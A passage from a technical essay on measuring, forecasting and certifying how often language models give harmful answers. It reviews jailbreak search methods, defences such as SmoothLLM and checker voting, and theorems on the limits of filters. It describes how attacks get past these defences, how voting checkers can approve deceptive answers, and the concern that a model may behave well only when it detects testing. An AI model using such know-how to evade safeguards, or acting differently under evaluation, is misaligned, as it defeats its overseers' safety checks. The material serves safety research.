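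Lin and colleagues built a program that searches for a single harmful answer above a probability threshold. The threshold depends on length because long texts have tiny probabilities. In the main experiment, it was one ten-thousandth of the average probability of the model's ordinary text of the same length. The program first draws ten answers at random, then searches the more promising branches for up to ten minutes per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers to 24.2% of 128 prompts, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens. On Llama 2, the figures were 7.0% and 3.9%.

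Each harmful answer found proves that the model can produce it, but an unsuccessful search proves much less. On Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% of searches ran out of time, and only about 6% of prompts had a search that finished without finding a harmful answer. On the 70B version, 41.4% of searches ran out of time and about 45% finished without finding one.

Even a completed search doesn't limit r. It shows that no single harmful answer exceeds the threshold, but a great many harmful answers below it could add up to a substantial probability. The same is true of the limits that Emde and colleagues proved on individual strings. Lin and colleagues say their threshold corresponds to failures that may occur once in 10,000 answers. They misread their own definition, because the threshold compares one harmful text with a typical text, and a typical long text is itself extremely improbable.

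A negative result can also depend on the sampling settings. When the researchers switched Llama 3.1 8B from top-p to top-k sampling, the share of prompts with a harmful answer rose from 24.2% to over 90%. For a model with an additional safety defence, the search found no harmful answers at the default settings, but it found them for 2.3% of prompts with top-k sampling. Lin and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the defence works well, though it doesn't give an upper limit on r for any prompt.

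A better proposal wouldn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose a tester makes n draws from a proposal that gives some group of answers a total probability of 3/n. About 5% of such tests will miss the whole group, so the tester can't rule out at 95% confidence that all of it is harmful. Since probabilities add up to 1, a proposal that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. Those others will generally include a group with a probability of 3/n under the proposal and more than 3/n under the original model. Without further knowledge about the unseen answers, n draws therefore can't support an upper limit on r below about 3/n, the limit plain sampling already gives when it finds no failures.

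With a million draws, the tester therefore can't certify that r is below three in a million, however good the proposal distribution is, although the estimate may be far smaller and may well be right. To certify a lower rate, the tester needs either a proof based on how the system produces its output, as with the bank's approved replies, or a justified assumption that undiscovered harmful answers resemble the known ones.

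## Can the failure rate over future prompts be forecast?

Importance sampling over answers holds the prompt fixed. An operator also wants to know how often the model will fail on future prompts, so a forecast has to treat the prompt as random too. The simplest case is a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

### Rare failures without output sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that use greedy decoding. They specified a distribution D of prompts and asked how often the model would rank a given token t first:

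P[M(x) = t], where the tester draws x from D and M(x) is the model's most probable next token.

If t stands for a harmful output, this is the average failure rate over D. Each r(x) is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of prompts that fail.

The eight distributions were artificial. One consisted of random English words, and another followed "She screamed:" or "He screamed:" with random capital letters and punctuation. The prompts had 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently at random. The models had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than any commercial chatbot. To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. They chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these ranked first among the model's outputs about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

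Lowering the temperature could not prevent these rare outputs, because it was already 0. The only randomness is in which prompts arrive.

Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is usually too few for plain sampling to find even one example. Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. One treats each position in the prompt separately and makes tokens that tend to raise the target's score more common there. The other changes the probability of the whole prompt:

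q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(score of t after prompt x / T).

Here T sets how strongly the proposal favours high-scoring prompts and is unrelated to output sampling. A program draws prompts from q using a random walk that changes one token at a time. Unlike the first method, this one can detect effects that depend on a combination of tokens, such as a target that scores highly only when the last two tokens match.

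The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate without finding any failing prompts. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next token's scores from them. The better of the two versions splits the activations into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. Suppose the target gets the highest score exactly when both parts are unusually high, and each part is high for one prompt in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts will probably contain no prompt where both are high, but about ten high values of each part. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial cases. Both parts are high in about 100 of these, so the estimate is one in a million. That is correct if the parts are independent, but the true rate is one in 1,000 if they are always high together and zero if they never are.

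The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimate differed from the true probability, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
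| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| One best guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach on all three models, and its random-walk version did best on the largest one. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. An error of a factor of five is fairly small when the true value could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

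A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which means finding prompts on which the model fails and training on them. If the search finds no such prompts, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it performed worse. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

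### Do extreme internal states match real prompts?

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses splitting for the same problem, breaking a rare event into likelier stages, but applies it to activations instead of text. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from real prompts. It ranks them by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the target comes first when the difference is above zero. At each stage, it keeps the top 40% of the sets, copies them and randomly shifts the copies. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, since 0.4²³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

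The shifted copies should remain typical of the activations that prompts from D produce. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of those activations, so the researchers fitted a smooth approximation to the activations from about 65,000 prompts.

They reused Wu and Hilton's benchmark but left out the adjustment based on true probabilities. The next table gives the average penalty for errors on the four-layer model under two scoring rules, where lower is better.

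| Method | Roughly equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 28 | 4,547 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 707 | 538,000 |

Importance sampling now comes last because it often found no failing prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had replaced those zeros with small positive numbers. The researchers also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results. That method ranks first under the second rule because it tends to overestimate.

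The case for splitting is weaker than the first column suggests. When the researchers removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token.

Activations can vary continuously, while prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so the program can reach a state that no prompt produces and count it as a failure. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but the benchmark can't measure how serious it is. Every token in it came first several times in the reference runs, so real prompts produce each one. A better test would use a token that no prompt in D can produce, because any positive estimate for it would be a false alarm.

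The approximation can also make the estimates too low. On the hardest distribution, random hexadecimal characters, the researchers tried several assumptions about how common extreme activations are. None of the 12 estimates was more than 1,000 times too low under the most generous assumption, but 11 were when the researchers assumed a bell curve. The result depends on an assumption about activations more extreme than any in the sample. The researchers say their method is "not a formal safety-certification method" and recommend checking its estimates against real prompts.

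### How the largest value grows

When a model samples its output, r(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and much of the risk in a large deployment may come from the few prompts with the highest values. A test of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include the worst of the next million. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies such maxima. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

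Take a quantity that exceeds any level t with probability e⁻ᵗ. Among n independent draws, the expected number above t is n × e⁻ᵗ, which equals 1 when t = ln n. The largest of 100 draws is therefore typically around 4.6, and the largest of 10,000 around 9.2. The chance that all n draws stay below ln n + z is

(1 − e⁻ᶻ / n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−e⁻ᶻ) for large n.

The right-hand side is the Gumbel distribution. It doesn't contain n, so more draws raise the maximum without changing how it varies around its typical level.

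The maximum grows differently for other quantities. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², a hundred times more draws makes the typical maximum ten times larger. If the quantity has a ceiling, the maximum gradually approaches it. The field's central theorem is that if the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution must be one of three: the Gumbel, the Fréchet for heavy tails such as 1/t², or the Weibull for many quantities with a ceiling.

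For a quantity of the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of draws above a level falls almost linearly as the level rises. A forecaster can fit a line to the highest values in a small sample and extend it to unobserved levels.

### From a thousand prompts to ninety thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models. They call the chance that a prompt produces a chosen behaviour its elicitation probability. When the behaviour is harmful output, this is r(x). They first convert each probability to a score,

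ψ = −ln(−ln r),

which can take any value, positive or negative. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n future prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln r for the worst prompt by the same factor.

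For example, in an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 might have r above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 might have r above 10⁻⁴. Between these two thresholds, −ln r falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds repeatedly gives the rest of the table.

| Number of prompts | −ln r for the worst prompt | Highest r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
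| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, yet the forecast predicts that a much larger deployment will include prompts that fail regularly. But the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second measured value had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

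To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. In the main experiments, the behaviour they measured was producing one specific sentence containing harmful information, because the probability of a given sentence can be computed in a single pass through the model. This understates the chance of a harmful answer, since the model could put the same information in many other ways.

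The next table compares the straight-line fit with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Each error is the average factor by which the forecasts were off, converted from the logarithmic errors in the paper.

| Forecast | Straight line through the tail | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the future prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
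| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one answer per prompt | 19 | 330 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Since the average error was a factor of 47, the 28% of forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have missed by an average factor of at least about 2,500. Most of the large misses presumably concerned tiny probabilities, because the forecasts differed from the true values by less than two percentage points on average. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so their errors were more often on the cautious side.

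Output sampling matters again in the last row of the table. Jones and colleagues found that the chance in that row could be high even when no single prompt looked dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer to any prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. An operator would most want to know when this probability is below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in the larger set, and the method predicted 75% of those cases.

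The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only "slightly more extrapolation". This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a line that looks straight over the first part of that range may bend later. They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more computation for training, and they suggest testing the other two types as well.

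There is also some evidence that the line bends. Forecasts used to choose between two models for writing test prompts were slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast. A ceiling on r(x), like the one in Biroli's formula, would cause this, because the straight line continues past it towards 100%. Overestimating a safeguard's failure rate is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it could lead a developer to hold back a system that is safe enough.

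SABER forecasts results for more attempts at known requests, while the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts how bad the worst new prompt will be. The second forecast matters more to an operator who can block repeated attempts but can't control what people ask.

### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with importance-sampling estimates of r(x), which cover every answer that the harm judge flags. They pooled their 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each of 309 requests, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation prompts with r(x) at or below a threshold τ. The forecast chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is then

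1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the evaluation prompts have r(x) above 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts were reliable at different thresholds.

The test was easier than forecasting for a real deployment, though. The description suggests that the rewordings were split individually, not by request. If so, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Every request in the deployment set therefore almost certainly also appeared in the evaluation set, in a different wording. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about new requests. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have made the test stricter.

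The formula also gives zero probability to any r(x) above the highest value in the evaluation set. If that value is 0.5, then F(0.6) = 1, and the forecast chance of exceeding 0.6 is zero even for a billion new prompts. Angell and colleagues discuss extreme value theory but do not use its limiting distributions in their forecast. They suggest combining their estimates of r(x) with the straight-line fit, which would address this problem. However, any error that importance sampling makes on both sets would remain. If the proposal misses the same kind of harmful answer in both, the forecast will match the estimates for the deployment set, but both will be too low.

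### When the prompts change

All these methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but an operator can allow for moderate changes. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the average failure rate can rise at most k-fold, because each term D(x) × r(x) in the sum grows at most k-fold. For the same reason, the level of r(x) that one new prompt in n exceeds can't be higher than the level that one old prompt in k × n exceeded. In the example with 1,000 evaluation prompts, an operator who expects 10,000 new prompts and allows for a tenfold change should plan for a highest r(x) of 1.7% instead of 0.2%.

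This reasoning fails for prompts absent from the test, because no finite k covers them. For instance, a service tested only in English might gain Chinese-speaking users. Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini that translating harmful requests into Chinese can raise the rate of harmful answers, an increase that no amount of English test data would reveal.

An attacker who optimises causes a larger error, even if every prompt they try could have appeared in the test. For example, a random guess at a lock with ten dials of ten digits each has a one-in-ten-billion chance of opening it, so a forecast based on random guesses would correctly predict that a million of them will almost certainly fail. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a person who listens can open the lock in at most 100 tries, and the forecast does not apply to them. Similarly, in Anthropic's coding tests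 of Claude Opus 5, nobody could have predicted from the first automated attacker's results how often the better-trained one would succeed.

Wu and Hilton suggest that the problem could in principle be avoided by choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. Their concern is a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. With greedy decoding, a single failing prompt x adds its probability D(x) to the average failure rate, so an average below the smallest such probability would rule out any failure. But if all 30-token prompts in their models' vocabulary are equally likely, each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, far smaller than the 10⁻⁹ at which their experiments stopped.

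Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the distribution of prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They hope that past prompts will be representative for many kinds of risk. They also discuss searching for bad prompts directly during evaluation, but object that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution. The first objection is sound for ordinary users, who are unlikely to stumble on a one-in-a-trillion prompt, but much weaker for attackers, who may send exactly such a prompt. The second applies to both groups. Jones and colleagues recommend weighing the assumptions behind forecasts against those behind searches. An operator who faces ordinary users and attackers has reason to use both methods.

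They also propose forecasting in real time. The operator would track the highest r(x) among recent prompts, update the fitted line as new prompts arrive, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This replaces the assumption that future prompts resemble the test set with the weaker one that next week's prompts resemble this week's. It should work well when changes are gradual, such as the arrival of users who speak another language.

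Forecasting would also take a lot of computation, because one answer to a prompt is weak evidence about r(x), so the operator would have to sample many more answers or use importance sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that the fit needs only the ten highest values, so the operator could stop sampling early for prompts that look safe. Sudden changes would still be a problem. If an attacker perfects a prompt on a copy of an open model, the prompt won't appear in the operator's records until the attacker sends it.

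## Can a guarantee cover prompts that an attacker chooses?

An attacker looks for the prompt with the highest r(x), so a guarantee that covers attackers has to state that r(x) ≤ ε for every prompt in a set S. Something also has to stop the attacker from sending a prompt outside S.

A museum kiosk might have 1,000 buttons, each of which sends a fixed question to a language model. Visitors can't type, so S is those 1,000 questions. If the operator opens the kiosk only when every question has gone through 3,000 draws without a failure, they can be 95% confident that r(x) is at most about 0.001 for all of them. This is because any bad question, meaning one with a higher r(x), would have at most a 5% chance of passing. In practice, an operator would probably remove the questions that failed and keep the rest. If every r(x) were just above 0.001, about 50 bad questions would then pass by luck and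 stay on the kiosk.

The Bonferroni correction solves this problem, as it did for repeated tests of a filter. It rests on the union bound: the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the errors are independent. For 1,000 questions, it gives

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 1,000, so n ≈ 9,900.

Every question that has 9,900 clean draws can stay, with 95% confidence that none of those kept has r(x) above 0.001. The whole test takes up to 9.9 million draws. The number of draws needed per question grows slowly as questions are added. A million questions would need about 16,800 clean draws each, or 16.8 billion in total. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, one run per question would be enough. The guarantee is therefore still possible with random sampling, but it takes about ten thousand times as many runs.

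The method isn't feasible if a text box replaces the buttons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all. A guarantee for free text therefore has to cover prompts that nobody has tested.

### Voting over randomly altered copies

One way to cover untested prompts is to make similar prompts get similar treatment. Randomized smoothing, which researchers first used to protect image classifiers, does this by altering the input at random before the model receives it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea to language models:

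1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Have the harm judge label each answer.
4. Take a vote, and return one of the answers on the winning side. A tie counts as harmless.

Let α be the chance that one altered copy gets a harmless answer. The copies are independent draws, so the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds with probability

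Σ [N! / (t! (N − t)!)] × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

| Chance that one copy gets a harmless answer, α | Defence succeeds with 10 copies | With 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 20% | 3% | under 0.01% |

With voting, adding copies brings the system closer to certain refusal if α is above one half and closer to certain failure if α is below one half.

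The defender makes the random choices, as in the Miller–Rabin test, but no theorem guarantees that α exceeds one half for every harmful prompt. Robey and colleagues instead assume that the attack depends on a block of added text, fails whenever at least k characters of that block change, and otherwise works. Then α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k of those characters, which is a counting problem. The assumption has some support, since changing 10% of the characters reduced the success rate of one well-known attack to below 1%.

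Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state a condition that applies to any defence of this type. The vote fails with probability at most δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For δ = 5%, α must be at least 89% with 10 copies and 62% with 100. They call the bound tight, although the exact binomial formula requires only about 70% with 10 copies. Their own method repairs each altered copy, for instance by paraphrasing it, so that the model doesn't read garbled text. The theorem still doesn't establish whether α is high enough for the prompt an attacker sends.

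Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the original assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attacks succeed gradually less often as more characters change, instead of failing abruptly at k. They therefore allow for the attack to succeed on a small share of altered copies even after k changes. In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, the attack text makes up 100 of them, and each copy has 24 random changes. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of at most 5% after six changes to the attack text. About 98% of copies have at least six such changes, so α is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. With the ten copies they recommend, the formula predicts that the attack succeeds 0.002% of the time.

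That prediction treats an average over attack texts as if it applied to each one. Suppose 5% of attack texts survive any change and the other 95% never do. The average survival rate is still 5%, but voting doesn't stop the resilient texts, so attacks succeed 5% of the time however many copies the defender makes. An attacker who finds a resilient text can also keep using it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that their fitted curves may not apply to other attacks or models.

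### A certificate for nearby prompts

A certificate can avoid other assumptions about the attack if it applies only when the attacker changes a limited amount of the prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens instead of altering characters. Each copy of the prompt keeps the operator's fixed template and a random selection of the user's tokens, and the model decides whether to refuse based on what remains.

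Take a harmful request of 100 tokens, and let each copy keep 10 of them. An attacker replaces R tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

P₀ = C(100 − R, 10) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A copy without any replaced tokens is identical to a copy of the original request, so the model treats it in the same way. The attacker can therefore lower the share of refusals by at most 1 − P₀.

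If at least 90% of the original request's copies lead to a refusal, then at least 55% still do after four replacements, because P₀ is 65%. After five replacements, the guaranteed share drops to 48%, which is less than a majority. The certificate therefore covers up to four replaced tokens, however the attacker chooses them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is more than 10²⁵ prompts, far too many to test, but randomness under the defender's control makes it possible to certify them all. Testing 66 copies is enough to establish the 90% figure at 99.9% confidence, the level Cheng and colleagues typically use, if all of them lead to a refusal.

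However, the published condition for the certificate is too lax. If p is the lower limit on the share of copies that lead to a refusal, the argument above requires 2p − 1 > 2 − 2P₀, but Cheng and colleagues use 1 − 2P₀ on the right-hand side. In the example, their condition would certify 19 replacements instead of 4, although 19 could in principle cut the share of refusals to about 1%. The error affects the certified distances but not the measured results. On Llama-3, the defence cut the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a defence that alters characters.

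Under the correct condition, P₀ must exceed one half for the certificate to cover even one replaced token, so each copy must hide more than half of the user's text. Ordinary models perform poorly with so little context, so Cheng and colleagues first train the model on requests with hidden tokens.

The set S for such a certificate contains the prompts within a few replacements of one that the system already refuses. An attacker can use a prompt outside S by writing the same request from scratch in different words.

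### An audit of the certificates

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several defences against prompts that read as ordinary language and carry their intent in the meaning of the whole text. They collected 100 such prompts from public sources and sent them to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, for an average compliance rate of 13.3%. With SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt, the average was 15.2%.

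Changing a few characters doesn't alter what such a prompt means, so α stays close to the model's ordinary refusal rate and the vote has little to amplify. The defence even seemed to hurt Phi-4, whose compliance rose from 24% to 38%. But that was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of it may be due to chance.

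A defence called Erase-and-Check did no better, at 13.2%. It deletes more and more tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter detects the attack at least as often as it detects the original request alone. This guarantee needs no randomness and covers every possible ending up to that length. It doesn't help when the harmful meaning is spread through the whole prompt and no deletion reveals a plainer request.

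Pratap and colleagues also worked out how many copies are needed for a vote to certify anything. If all N copies agree, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval for the majority's true share is 0.025^(1/N). That is 48% for five copies and 54% for six, so even a unanimous vote of five doesn't show that most altered copies would get the same verdict. A system that votes over three copies to save money may still block some attacks, but its votes can't support a certificate at that confidence level.

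The audit used prompts that were already in circulation and that nobody had adapted to the defences. Even so, the prompts fell outside the certified sets, so the certificates' failure to stop them doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

### Do repeated checks fail independently?

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, apply voting to the answer instead of the prompt. One model writes an answer, and n checkers, which are copies of a language model running at a temperature above zero, each approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the system discards the answer and generates another. Let b be the share of answers that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad or a good answer gets enough approvals. The share of released answers that are bad is

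b × p_b / [b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g].

In one test, a customer-service bot was told not to reveal a password, but a single attack prompt got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 answers. Each checker approved 18% of the bad answers and 95% of the good ones. With six checkers, the predicted share of bad answers among those released was 2.2%, and the researchers found 3.2% in 1,000. They report an approval threshold of four, but their formula gives 2.2% only with a threshold of three. With four, it gives about 0.35%.

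The formula assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of approval. Suppose instead that 20% of answers are bad, and that 1% of the bad answers are deceptive. Each checker approves 95% of good answers, 99% of deceptive ones, and 10% of other bad ones, so the average approval rate for bad answers is about 11%. With 20 checkers and a threshold of 15 approvals, the formula predicts that about one in 100 billion released answers will be bad. The true figure is one in 400, because the checkers approve nearly every deceptive answer, and adding more checkers would not change that.

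For any single answer, the checkers' random draws are independent, but the checkers all read the same text and so share the same weakness. In the password test, each checker also read the attack prompt, so an attacker's words reached all of them. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, but they concede that nobody can fully guarantee this condition. In their second estimate, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer, a one-in-a-trillion failure rate costs 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. That estimate rests on 50 answers to one attack prompt, far too few to rule out a deceptive kind of answer that would invalidate it.

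Using different models might make the errors less alike. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw an answer from one of several models chosen at random and compare the probabilities that all the models assign to it. Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe. The system releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If a compromised model assigns a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the other two assign it 10⁻⁶, the release probability is about 5 in a million. The system tries up to R times and abstains if it has not released an answer. For every prompt, the chance of harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models.

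This limit holds even if an attacker controls the third model completely. It doesn't help if one prompt raises the risk of all three, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work across many models. They therefore expect the method to be more useful against a hidden flaw planted in one model than against jailbreaks. The models also have to give similar probabilities to the same acceptable answers. Ordinary language models often don't, so the system may abstain too often to be useful.

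### How long a prompt the attacker needs

The two sources of failure meet in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which also gives the length of prompt that makes a rare behaviour likely. Let w be the initial weight of the model's badly behaved component, and let β be the amount by which each sentence of a suitable prompt raises the logarithm of that component's odds on average. To bring the model's behaviour within δ of the bad component's, on their scoring scale, the attacker needs a prompt of about

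[ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4] / β sentences.

With w = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.01 and β = 1, that is about 20 sentences. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20, and the model's behaviour changed after roughly three sentences.

Extra sampling by the defender adds little protection in this theory. If the system draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the prompt an attacker needs grows by only ln(n)/β sentences. With β = 20, choosing the best of 1,000 answers would lengthen that prompt by about a third of a sentence. Instructions from the operator help more, since the required prompt grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more text to outweigh the model's own refusals.

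The theorem requires more than a positive probability of bad output, although summaries of it can give the impression that this is enough. The bad component must stay bad after any prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one, and its weight must shift as the prompt grows. The imaginary system that refuses 999,999 times in a million has a positive chance of bad output, but the theorem doesn't cover it because no prompt can change that chance.

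Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so the experiments used stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and compared it with the original, for behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before it. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to reach with a prompt. The theorem does not settle whether a limit on prompt length could protect a model whose w is small enough.

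### What filters can't do

That argument doesn't apply to a separate filter, because the prompt doesn't shift the filter's weights in the same way. But other theorems address filters directly. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that such a program can't make every result safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always gives similar prompts similar rewrites.

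A simple example shows why. All prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how dangerous they are, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The program leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so as prompts approach 0.5, their rewrites do too. A program without sudden jumps must therefore also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though it isn't safe.

A program that does jump can avoid the problem by leaving prompts below 0.5 alone and blocking the rest, as ordinary filters do. Real prompts are also separate strings rather than points on a continuous line. For separate strings, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a rewriting program that always succeeds must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. This restriction is mild, since an operator may be happy to replace every harmful prompt with the same harmless one. Their theorems do not cover blocklists, output filters, safety training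 or human review.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a result that does apply to filters that block. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that nobody can read without a set amount of computation. Under that assumption, some language models have harmful prompts that an input filter can't distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model, because the model can do enough computation to uncover the hidden meaning and the filter can't. Real input filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. In a test with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%, although a larger filter might have caught more.

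The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any particular product is one of them. It also leaves open whether a filter could succeed if it had as much computing power as the model or access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, even those with more computing time than the model, but only for harm that is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

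In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion about filters that judge the meaning of an output. If a user can have the model disguise its answer in any reversible way, and the filter doesn't know the disguise, any text could be a harmful answer. A filter that must never let harm through would therefore have to block everything. This is a worst case, because current models can't follow every such instruction and a filter that also reads the prompt may discover the disguise. But even if the filter judges every text correctly, a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful.

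None of these limits on filters depends on output sampling. They would apply equally if the model and filter always gave the same result for the same prompt.

### Thirteen models, thirteen failures

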